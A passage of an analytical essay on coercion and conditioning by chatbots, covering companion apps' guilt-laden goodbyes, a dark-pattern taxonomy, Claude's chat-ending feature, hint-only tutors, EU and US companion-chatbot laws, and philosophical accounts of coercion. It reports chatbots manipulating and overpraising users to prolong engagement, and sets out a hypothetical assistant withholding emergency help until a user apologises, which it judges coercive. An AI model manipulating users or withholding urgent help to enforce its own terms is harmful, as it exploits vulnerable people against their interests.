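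Reddit posts can't show how common such problems are, or whether the apps caused them. People who join a forum about quitting are likely to be worse off than most users, and no clinician examined them. Some researchers reject the idea of chatbot addiction because they see too little evidence that it harms people's lives. Dozens of people did report such harm in the posts, which partly answers that objection. The posts give less support to the idea that manipulative goodbyes keep people using the apps. Role-play accounted for 125 cases and companionship for 86, while Shen and colleagues found complaints about emotional manipulation in only 11 entries. Users more often explained their attachment by what the chatbot gave them, such as intimacy, escape or a character made to order.

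### Whether guilt can coerce

Guilt might coerce people who are free to close the app, even though it did not explain why anyone stayed in the main experiment. The participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, so the researchers expected little guilt. By contrast, about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to earlier research by De Freitas reported in the Harvard Gazette. The same words might have far more force after a year of nightly conversation, but none of these experiments has tested that.

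Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to software but respond socially anyway. But a few people in Shen's study liked chatbots precisely because nothing they said could hurt a chatbot, and a plea would presumably have little effect on them.

People can coerce each other through guilt. Someone who threatens suicide if a partner leaves may trap that partner without using physical force. After the main experiment, one participant wrote on Reddit that Jessie had reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had made this threat. The threat works because the partner believes that something terrible will happen. Most users do not believe that about a chatbot. For someone who does, "I need you" is a false claim that makes leaving seem cruel, and it could be coercive in much the same way.

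For everyone else, these pleas are better described as manipulation. Under the working definition, coercive conditioning requires control over something the person needs or is owed. A plea withholds nothing, since a user who closes the app anyway can open it tomorrow and find the same companion.

That would change if the companion were colder the next day to users who had left early. A lonely person who relied on it would then have to stay longer to be sure of comfort the next day. None of these studies looked for such a pattern, but researchers could easily test for it by opening two sets of accounts, using one to leave at the first goodbye and the other to give in to the plea, and comparing the warmth of the replies the next day. Rauh's team did reopen the apps after breaks of 4 and 25 hours. They report messages of concern about the user's absence, which put some pressure on people but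 do not punish them by withdrawing affection.

### Thirty-seven patterns

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) contains the fullest list of ways in which a chatbot's design could work against its users. The 37 entries cover privacy, misleading information, engagement, emotional attachment and money. "Dark pattern" is a designers' term for a feature that manipulates users against their own interests.

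The number counts patterns that could apply to chatbots, which the researchers collected from earlier work on websites, games and other technology. They then looked for examples and did not find one for every pattern. The list includes cute avatars and factual errors alongside deliberate pressure, and the report says that some patterns are harmless or even welcome in the right setting. The patterns below bear most directly on whether a user can leave.

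| Pattern | Evidence in the report |
|---|---|
| Guilt when the user says goodbye | Observed in companion apps, including one that asked a user not to "leave cruelly" |
| Rewards for logging in on consecutive days | Observed on Replika |
| A teaser at the end of an answer | Observed on ChatGPT |
| A prominent button to continue and a faint one to stop | Observed in ChatGPT's own reminder to take a break |
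| A blurred picture that the user must pay to see | Observed on Replika |
| Making rewards more random to hold attention | Possible; chatbots' answers vary anyway, but the report cites no company that increases this on purpose |
| Reminding users of their loneliness to keep them talking | Possible; no documented case |
| Using a moment of distress to sell or advertise | No evidence that companies do this |
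| Charging users to avoid losing something they already have | Not yet observed in chatbots |

The observed patterns mostly waste users' time, take small sums from them or cause some irritation. The last pattern is still hypothetical, but it comes closest to coercive conditioning. Joshi and colleagues imagine a company that threatens to erase a companion's memories of a user unless the user buys a subscription. When OpenAI retired the GPT-4o model, some ChatGPT users were distressed, and one called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Joshi and colleagues cite this distress as a sign of how much pressure such a threat could exert.

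Such a company would be charging people for something they already had, as Patton did with meals, and Ayllon's later rule would forbid it. Users have a much better claim to two years of their own messages than to a chatbot's affection, whatever the terms of service say. The CDT report recommends that companies let people export their data as well as delete it. A user who could take the conversations and the character's settings to another app would have much less to lose by refusing to pay.

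## Assistants that end a chat or hold back an answer

Companion apps often press users to keep chatting, whereas Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can end some conversations. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced the change that August. Claude can end a chat when a user keeps abusing it or asking for seriously harmful material, such as sexual content involving children, but only after it has refused and tried several times to steer the conversation somewhere useful. It can also end a chat if the user asks it to.

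### One lost thread

After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it, but keeps the account and all other conversations and can start a new chat at once. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there. For example, someone whose chat ends at message 40 could rewrite message 35 and keep everything before it.

Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. People in that state can be very abusive, and an assistant that left because of the abuse would cut off possible help.

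Anthropic lets Claude end some chats mainly to protect Claude's possible welfare, not to improve the user. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but regards letting it leave distressing conversations as a precaution with little downside. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 consistently avoided harmful tasks and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could. Anthropic also describes a pattern of "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content. Nobody knows whether Claude experiences anything when it behaves this way, but users lose so little that the feature would be hard to call coercive either way.

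Ending a chat might still change what users do. Losing a thread could work as a punishment even though Anthropic doesn't intend it as one, but it would probably be a weak one because users can start a new chat with one click. For people who enjoy provoking the model, getting it to end the chat might even be a reward. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes an attempt to trigger the feature in which the model kept chatting.

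Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment but does not appear to have published any results. The clearest later change is that the feature now also works in Claude Code, a programming tool. Askell and Carlsmith mention this in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, where they list the feature among the company's steps for the models' welfare.

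OpenAI has since announced a harsher interruption. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*, in November 2026 the company added warnings and temporary pauses in access to ChatGPT as part of its work against online child sexual abuse. Here the company does want to change what people do, to protect children rather than the user. That is a good reason to stop someone, but a pause in access presumably also blocks help with unrelated tasks, so it needs an exception for emergencies more than Claude's feature does.

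### Hints before answers

A milder case is a tutoring program that withholds the answer to a student's question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, gives an example in which a developer has set up the assistant as a maths tutor and told it to give a 14- or 15-year-old hints rather than solutions. The student tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and solve a word problem about a rectangular garden. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant offers to work through the problem with the student and asks how to turn the description into an equation.

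If the student calls the width *w*, the equation is *w*(*w* + 3) = 40. The tutor might then ask for two numbers that differ by 3 and multiply to 40, and the student would get 5 and 8. Each hint follows an attempt at the previous step, so this is a small case of shaping. The student can't switch the shaping off, because OpenAI's rules rank a developer's instructions above a user's. Those rules don't stop the student from opening a different chatbot in another tab.

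The study modes in the main consumer assistants let learners choose whether to use them. ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025, asks what the learner already knows, breaks the topic into steps, and checks understanding with questions. It is the ordinary model with extra instructions, and users can turn it off mid-conversation. Google's Guided Learning, in Gemini, and Anthropic's learning mode for Claude work similarly. These modes suit people who have already decided to learn, but they don't prevent anyone who just wants the answer from getting it.

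An early school experiment suggests why a teacher might prefer a tutor that students can't switch off. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high school students. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students were in Turkey and practised maths in one of three groups. Later they all worked without AI.

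| Group | Help during practice | Practice results, compared with no AI | Later results without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Textbooks and other ordinary materials | – | – |
| GPT Base | A chatbot much like ChatGPT | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | A chatbot that gave hints and drew on teachers' input | 127% better | About the same |

Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The chatbot always gave one, though it was right only about 51% of the time. In behavioural terms, its answers rewarded asking, so the students practised that instead of algebra.

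The hints prevented most of this harm, but when students worked without GPT Tutor, their large advantage in practice disappeared and they did no better than students who had used a textbook. The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as hints, because the teachers' input helped GPT Tutor avoid errors. Current models rarely get school algebra wrong, which would remove one source of harm but make copying more tempting.

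A newer trial is more encouraging. In *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi reported on 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Some got help by text from human tutors, and others from LearnLM, a Google model that guides pupils with questions. A human tutor checked each LearnLM message before sending it. Pupils who had worked with LearnLM then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. This suggests that a tutor of this kind can teach, but it doesn't show that withholding answers was the reason, because no group had a chatbot that gave answers freely.

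### Six ways to slow a reply

Withholding answers can also serve adults who worry that a chatbot does too much of their thinking. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chatbot that made its answers harder to get or use. Twenty-four people each wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with every version, another with ordinary ChatGPT and another with no AI, then rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

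| Version | What the user has to put up with | Sense of ownership (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | Nothing | 2.0 |
| Hold Reveal | The reply is blurred unless the user holds down four keys, which takes both hands | 3.0 |
| User Echo | The user must draft an answer before the model replies | 3.0 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply disappears after 15 seconds, and the user must slide a timer to see it again | 3.2 |
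| Less is More | Each reply is one sentence long | 3.4 |
| Think Multiplier | The user must write at least 20 words, and gets back about half as many as they wrote | 3.9 |
| Elenchus | The model replies only with questions | 4.3 |
| No AI | The user writes alone | 4.7 |

People also remembered their writing better with Elenchus than with any other assistant tested. At the end of the session, they could recall about 78% of what they had written with it, compared with 38% with ordinary ChatGPT and 88% when they wrote alone.

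All six versions took more effort to use than ordinary ChatGPT, and on average people took longer with each of them than with no AI. The study had too few participants and its tasks were too short to show whether the extra effort helps with longer work, or whether people would keep any good habits once the obstacles were removed.

Think Multiplier shows how easily a contingency can reward the wrong thing. It replied only to people who wrote enough, to get them to explain what they wanted. One person padded requests with strings of repeated letters, another pasted in the model's own earlier text, and a third complained of writing "things for the sake of writing things". The reply reinforced any text that got past the word counter, whether or not the person had thought about it.

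Chen and Gero rejected some designs before the experiment. They tried making people wait a long time for each reply, but dropped the idea because it risked feeling punitive. That was sensible, because a long wait might discourage people from using a chatbot at all, but it doesn't improve what they do with the answer. Many participants, when asked to design their own version, wanted obstacles they could turn on and off. A student might want questions when studying for an exam and a straight answer when checking a date.

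### Saying please to a speaker

Voice assistants have used rewards to teach children manners. In 2018 Amazon added a feature to its children's service for Alexa that thanked children for asking so nicely when they said "please". Google introduced a similar one, called Pretty Please. A child who forgot the word still got the song or the answer, so only the praise depended on saying it.

The toy company Mattel planned a stricter rule for Aristotle, its speaker for children's bedrooms. Parents could have set it to respond only when a child said "please". Mattel cancelled the device in 2017, after complaints about privacy and child development. The stricter rule might well have worked faster, but a child who forgot to say "please" would have got no answer. That matters little when a child asks for a song, but more when a child wakes in the night and asks the speaker to turn on the light.

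Such lessons may not carry over well to people. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Alexis Hiniker and colleagues taught 22 children that saying "bungo" would make a slow-talking character on a screen speed up. All of them learned to say it, a case of negative reinforcement. Most then tried it on a parent, often as a joke, but few used it with a researcher who spoke slowly. Children seem to notice who responds to a word, so praise from a smart speaker may mainly teach them to be polite to the device.

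### An apology before the answer

Most of these features aim to change what people do, and several leave the user no way to switch them off.

| Feature | Aims to change conduct? | Who benefits? | Does the user know? | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude ends a chat | No | Claude, if it has any welfare | Yes, when it happens | No, but a new chat is available |
| ChatGPT pauses access | Yes | Children at risk of abuse | Yes | No |
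| A school's tutor gives only hints | Yes | The student | Usually, from the replies | No |
| A study mode | Yes | The student | Yes | Yes |
| Obstacles to a reply | Yes | The writer | Yes | Not in the experiment |
| Praise for "please" | Yes | The child and the family | Parents do, but a small child may not | Only a parent can |

A feature is not coercive just because users can't change its settings. The student with the garden problem can't turn the hints on or off, but still has a textbook, a teacher and other chatbots, and loses nothing by closing the program. The hints would be harder to defend if they were the only help available the night before an exam that decided the student's future.

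An assistant might respond to an insult by refusing to help until the user apologises. If the user wants a birthday poem, this is irritating but not coercive, because they can apologise, write the poem themselves or go elsewhere, much like a customer whom a shopkeeper asks to be civil.

Suppose a man swears at the assistant over a failed recipe, and a minute later types that his daughter has swallowed drain cleaner. The assistant asks for an apology before answering. He will probably apologise immediately, and the relief of getting an answer may make him quicker to apologise next time. This could be very effective conditioning. It is also coercive under the working definition, because the assistant controls something he urgently needs and he has no time to refuse. He could and should ring the emergency services, but a frightened parent may not think of it when the assistant seems about to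 help.

The ease of apologising is a poor defence of the rule. The technician at Patton defended the price of meals in the same way. A user who is panicking, speaks little English or is eight years old may not understand that the assistant requires an apology. Even if every user apologised within ten seconds, the assistant would still be using a child's danger to teach her father to be polite.

### The developers' own rules

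Anthropic's rules would forbid this. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish between businesses limiting what Claude does and turning it against users. A business may restrict its Claude-based product to cooking, for example. Regardless of the business's wishes, Claude should by default give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. It should also tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It should not manipulate users against their interests with threats, false urgency or appeals that exploit their emotions. The emergency rule is broader than the exception in the chat-ending announcement, which mentions people who might harm themselves or others but not accidents.

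OpenAI's *Model Spec* covers the case less completely. It commits the company to giving people easy access to reliable safety information, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other businesses that use its models to do the same but doesn't require it, though those businesses must also follow its separate usage policies. The rules on steering are stricter. The assistant must not push users towards an agenda of its own by psychological manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by refusing to discuss a subject. It must not pursue revenue for OpenAI either. If someone short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough.

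The two companies also have rules about dependence. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can provide it. If the person has said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. This test is good but hard to apply to the students in Turkey, who asked for answers and did not mention wanting to learn. Many would probably have chosen the hints on reflection, especially after seeing their results.

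These documents describe what the companies want their models to do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the rulebook a target and gives several reasons why the company's models don't yet fully meet it. OpenAI also promises to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". The teasers that Joshi and colleagues saw at the end of ChatGPT's answers fit badly with that promise. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattery, but Claude was among the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues found overpraising users. Each company writes its own rules and largely decides what happens when a model breaks them, but publishing the rules lets outsiders point out where the models fall short.

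OpenAI has revised its rulebook repeatedly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another in October, which covered memory and personalisation, among other subjects. Both are relevant because an assistant that remembers a user could reward or punish them over months.

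Rules against dependence can lead an assistant to withhold affection. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who feels a little lonely. The assistant may offer sympathy and conversation, but not say that it wishes it could hold the user or that the user makes it happy. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI went further in October 2025, changing ChatGPT's default model to respond to signs of unhealthy attachment by encouraging users to contact other people and seek professional help. If a user turns to ChatGPT for affection and keeps getting suggestions to ring a friend, the habit may fade through extinction.

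This deliberately shapes users' behaviour for their own good. It seems justified, since ChatGPT still answers and users have no right to declarations of love from it. But someone who has no friend to call could experience it as another rejection. OpenAI reports that the change led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. That figure covers only ChatGPT's replies, so it does not show whether lonely users went on to talk to anyone else.

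## Laws on AI systems that manipulate users

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025, and several American states have since passed laws on companion chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic can't rewrite these laws whenever they choose, as they can their own rules. The laws mostly target particular techniques, or harm to children. None of them starts, as *Wyatt* did, from a list of goods that people must have regardless of how they behave.

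### The two European bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" in a way that seriously harms people. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator must show every element of the ban it relies on, and a plausible causal link between them. The European Commission's 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* define each element and give examples. They are not legally binding, as BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports, citing an official.

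The first element of Article 5(1)(a) is the technique. A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes by too quickly to notice, and a deceptive one might be a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. Manipulative techniques typically undermine free choice by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. They can meet this element even if people know about them but cannot control or resist the effect, so a visible score like Ani's is not automatically exempt.

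Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament pushed to widen the text. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to the Commission's guidelines, a model may learn to manipulate from its training data or because human feedback rewards it. Good intentions alone would not excuse a company that trained a chatbot to earn hearts and ended up with one that manipulated its users. The company would have a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken proper steps to prevent harm.

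The technique must also materially distort behaviour, which means having a substantial effect on it. Under Article 5(1)(a), it must do this by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they choose something they would not otherwise have chosen. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they can look at one person if the manipulation is personalised.

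Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require that the person's decision was impaired, on the assumption that children and other vulnerable people are already less able to protect themselves. But it covers only the listed vulnerabilities, and the Commission says loneliness isn't one of them because anyone can be lonely. A regulator trying to protect lonely adults from a companion app would therefore usually have to prove a violation of Article 5(1)(a), which is harder.

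The last element is significant harm, which may be physical, psychological or financial and must have happened or be reasonably likely. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Many cases will probably fail to meet this requirement. For example, the program in the two-square game steered players without their knowledge, but losing a few cents is not significant harm.

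The Commission's examples show how important this element is. A companion app could break the law if it makes users emotionally dependent in a way that may lead to suicidal behaviour. An app that uses human-like features to increase engagement is outside the ban if it uses no other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Two examples involve children. In one, which uses operant conditioning, a game studies each child and gives unpredictable rewards "through addictive reinforcement schedules" to encourage compulsive play. In the other, a toy offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture.

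### Persuasion that remains lawful

The guidelines treat persuasion as lawful when the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. A language course that uses subliminal techniques can be lawful if it explains them and users freely agree. Ordinary advertising is not inherently manipulative.

A stranger example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover it because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. That may be correct, since the law requires significant harm, but the example is a poor model for designers. They can tell people who want to stop smoking how the chatbot works, as the language course's users are told, and people who don't want to stop have a good reason to object.

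A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone can complain to them. No authority appears to have announced a fine under either ban by early December 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but do not appear to have changed either ban.

Consumer law may be more useful in ordinary cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not it causes significant harm. An app whose character sulks until the user buys a subscription might violate the directive even if nobody became ill.

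### The clause that California dropped

California's main law on companion chatbots, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. An early draft of SB 243 would have restricted reinforcement schedules by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) describes this as a ban on variable reinforcement. The news report *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* gives examples of the rewards lawmakers had in mind, including special messages, storylines and rare responses that users can unlock.

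The draft also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", which is far broader. Unpredictable rewards are fairly well defined, and an engineer could check an app's code for them. But almost any chatbot that asks a question, such as how a job interview went, is encouraging a response.

The clause was in the bill's 3 July 2025 version but had been removed by 4 September. The legislature's analyses give no reason. Technology companies' trade groups opposed the bill, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the clause would violate free speech. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) still included EFF's objection a week after the clause was removed. These objections probably contributed to the removal, but the record doesn't prove it.

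The clause on rewards had few determined defenders by the end. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support for the bill because of the September amendments. Its letter appears in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the final Assembly vote. The group's four main complaints were about weaker protections for minors, exemptions for games and smart speakers, the loss of independent audits and a delay in reporting, and it did not mention rewards.

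The law that passed requires operators to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People who suffer an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The judiciary committee explained that "injury in fact" means concrete harm, such as a worsening mental illness, so a missing notice would not be enough by itself.

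In September 2026 California passed another law, SB 1119. The California State Senate calls it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025 and whose parents campaigned for it. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), it removes SB 243's duties towards known minors and requires child-safety risk assessments and independent audits from July 2027.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, which would have required operators to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks, telling children they need to return often, or being "excessively sycophantic". It would also have limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day in total. Lawmakers later amended the bill, so the final law may not include all of these limits.

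### New limits in Washington, Oregon and elsewhere

In March 2026, Washington and Oregon passed laws on AI companions that take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm guide *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) warns companies that complying with California's SB 243 will not be enough, because both states also restrict manipulative ways of keeping people engaged.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has the more detailed list. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" if they know a user is a minor or the chatbot is directed at minors. These include:

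- prompting the user to return for emotional support;
- "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use";
- simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete an account;
- statements meant to discourage breaks;
- asking for purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship going.

The third item describes many of the replies that De Freitas's team recorded when users said goodbye. It does not obviously cover the promise of "one more thing", which kept people talking longest but involves no distress. A court would have to decide whether that promise discourages users from taking a break.

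Oregon's law requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. The requirement applies when an operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor, for example because the user keeps mentioning ninth-grade homework. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), the law covers only chatbots that do all three of the following: remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue.

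IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Idaho also passed a chatbot law in 2026. The law appears to bar operators from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase their use, a narrower version of the clause California dropped.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services, and a final version appears to have taken effect in July 2026. Under the draft, providers could not make psychological control or dependence a design goal, and companion services had to stop promptly when a user asked to leave. These rules would protect adults as well as children, whereas the American restrictions on engagement mostly protect minors.

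### Ten points for a confession

Suppose an app called Hearth gives users ten points for each day they confess something private to its character. If they miss a day, the character responds coldly until they confess again. A help page explains the rule. Ruth, who is 41 and lives alone, uses the app every night. So does Leo, who is 15 and gave his real age when he signed up.

| Law | Does it cover Ruth? | Does it cover Leo? | What someone would have to prove |
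|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Possibly | More likely | A substantial change in behaviour and significant harm; for Ruth, an impaired decision as well |
| California's SB 243 | No | No | Nothing in it restricts points or coldness |
| Washington's law | No | Probably | Hearth knew Leo's age and failed to take reasonable measures against a technique that prolongs an emotional relationship |
| Oregon's law | No | Possibly | Hearth counts as a companion and simulated emotional dependence |
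| Idaho's law | No | No | The points would have to be unpredictable |
| China's 2025 draft | Possibly | Possibly | Dependence was one of Hearth's design goals |

The points themselves are hard to challenge legally. Users receive them after every daily confession, so even the first half of California's abandoned clause would have allowed them. The second half would probably have prohibited them, because they encourage people to use the app more.

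The coldness is easier to challenge, but a European regulator acting for Ruth would still have a difficult case. Suppose she begins to sleep badly and becomes depressed. The regulator would need to show that the coldness impaired her judgement and led her to confess, and that this was likely to cause her illness. Hearth would point to its help page and say that she could have deleted the app. The best evidence might be the company's own tests. If users came back more often when the character turned cold than when it stayed friendly, the tests would show that the rule changed behaviour, but the regulator would still have to prove the harm.

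Leo's case in Europe is easier, because his age is a listed vulnerability and the regulator would not have to prove that his decision was impaired. The Commission also says that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

Washington's rule on simulated guilt and abandonment applies when a user indicates a desire to stop or cut down. The dispute would probably be about whether missing a day indicates that, since Leo may have missed it because he was at a friend's house. His lawyer would do better to argue that the character's coldness prolongs an emotional relationship, since the list of techniques starts with "including" and so is not complete. If the character also told Leo that he must come back every day, that would be close to one of the listed examples.

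Leo's family might still struggle to collect money. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* explains that people can sue for their actual losses, which a judge may increase up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000. But they have to sue under the state's consumer protection law, which requires an injury to business or property, such as a wasted subscription fee. Lost sleep would not qualify. The state's attorney general can act without showing such an injury.

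### Vague terms, free speech and adult users

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that SB 243 does not make clear what it means to "meet a user's social needs". It asked whether a chatbot that runs practice job interviews would count. This is a fair complaint about the definition, and Washington's term "excessive praise" is similarly vague. But a regulator could make such terms more precise, for example by adapting the method that Vennemeyer and colleagues used to measure excessive praise. A fixed list of forbidden sentences would be clearer, but a company could evade it by changing a few words.

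EFF raised a more serious objection, arguing that California's reward clause restricted speech, so the state would need a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what every adult could use. Courts had already blocked two other California laws meant to protect children online.

A rule against unpredictable points seems easier to defend than EFF acknowledged, because it governs when an app gives rewards without limiting what the character can say. A rule against simulated guilt does limit what the character can say. Washington's version is narrower than California's draft because it covers only minors, but courts have not yet ruled on it. EFF was right that there is still little evidence on how many people become dependent and whether rewards cause it.

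Rules that apply only to minors can also miss some of them. The Tech Oversight Project warned that operators can easily avoid knowing a user's age, and teenagers can give a false one, as Common Sense Media's testers did on Grok. Stricter age checks for all users would help, but adults would then have to give personal information to a company that may already hold private things they have told its chatbot.

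Adults may reasonably want a jealous character, or a game in which affection is hard to win. The IAPP article says the new laws "seek to regulate loneliness", and a legislature is poorly suited to decide how friendly a fictional partner should be. But choosing a difficult character is different from confiding in a kind one for months and then discovering that it turns cold when you miss a day. Lawmakers could protect that choice by requiring apps like Hearth to keep the coldness off until an adult turns it on, and to let the user turn it off again without losing the character or the conversations.

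## What the cases share and where they differ

A regulator could decide whether Hearth broke the law without deciding whether its coldness coerced Ruth. The second question requires an account of coercion. Philosophers have mostly sought one by comparing threats with offers, while behaviour analysts have studied punishment and the alternatives open to a person. Their accounts disagree, but together they suggest what to check in a ward, a prison or an app.

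### Threats, offers and the baseline

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* credits a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick with setting the terms of the modern debate. In Nozick's definition, slightly simplified, a coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and announces a consequence that would make doing it worse than not doing it. The other person believes the announcement and holds back, partly to avoid the consequence.

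An ordinary sale has much the same structure. A travel agent also attaches an unwelcome result to keeping one's money, since people who don't pay get no holiday. Nozick therefore separated threats from offers by comparing the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, the normal course of events. A robber is making a threat because someone who refuses gets hurt, which is worse than the baseline. The travel agent is making an offer, since a customer who refuses goes without a holiday, as they normally would.

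"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In *Coercion*, Kiener calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer judged by the statistical baseline, but a threat judged by the moral one. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

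Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is now the standard starting point, used the moral baseline and set two conditions for coercion. The proposer must threaten to make the person worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right, and the person must have no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers unless they commit a murder meets only the first condition.

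In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) objected that the moral baseline in Nozick's account makes coercion a mere by-product of some other moral argument, because people must first settle who has a right to what, and that settles everything that matters before they ask whether anyone was coerced. Zimmerman kept the statistical baseline and argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively prevents the other from starting in a better position.

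Zimmerman compares two factory owners. The first kidnaps a worker, abandons him on an island and then offers him a bad job as an alternative to starving. The second, who had no part in the kidnapping, owns the island's only other factory and offers him an equally bad job. According to Zimmerman, both exploit the worker, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland.

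### Alternatives, punishment and countercontrol

Goldiamond (1974), in *Toward a constructional approach to social problems*, found it unsurprising that people would scrutinise behaviour modification at a time of growing concern for the rights of prisoners and patients. Behaviour analysts have tried to define coercion without using moral terms. Goldiamond's measure of freedom counts the different behaviours that will get someone a thing they critically need, then subtracts one. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* applies this measure to captive animals. If an animal can get food only by walking into a crate, it has 1 − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom and is in that sense coerced. If touching a target also produces the food, the animal has one degree of freedom.

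This makes coercion a matter of degree. *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* points out that a trainer can make an animal freer by teaching it another response that gets the same result. The break card did this for Maya, who could then end the lesson by asking as well as by walking off.

The number of degrees of freedom can be misleading, though. A ward that paid meal tokens for any of ten chores would give its patients nine degrees of freedom, but a patient who refused all ten would still miss lunch. To avoid coercion, the ward must offer at least one way to get lunch that doesn't involve doing what the staff want.

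Sidman (1993), in *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion*, defined coercion as control through punishment, the threat of punishment, or negative reinforcement. This definition is broad enough to include telling a child to eat the vegetables or go without dessert. Sidman accepted that emergencies sometimes call for punishment, but rejected it as a principle of treatment. Punishment stops behaviour without teaching anything in its place, and people respond by escaping or by punishing back. It also rewards the punisher, so a therapist who once stops a child's screaming with a shock is likely to use the shock again, and may not be able to tell whether they are using it because nothing else works.

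A reward seems to pass this test, but it may depend on an earlier loss. Sidman lists deprivation, restriction and loss among the threats that people use to control each other. Calling lunch a reward is therefore a weak defence of a hospital that closes its dining room and then charges for entry.

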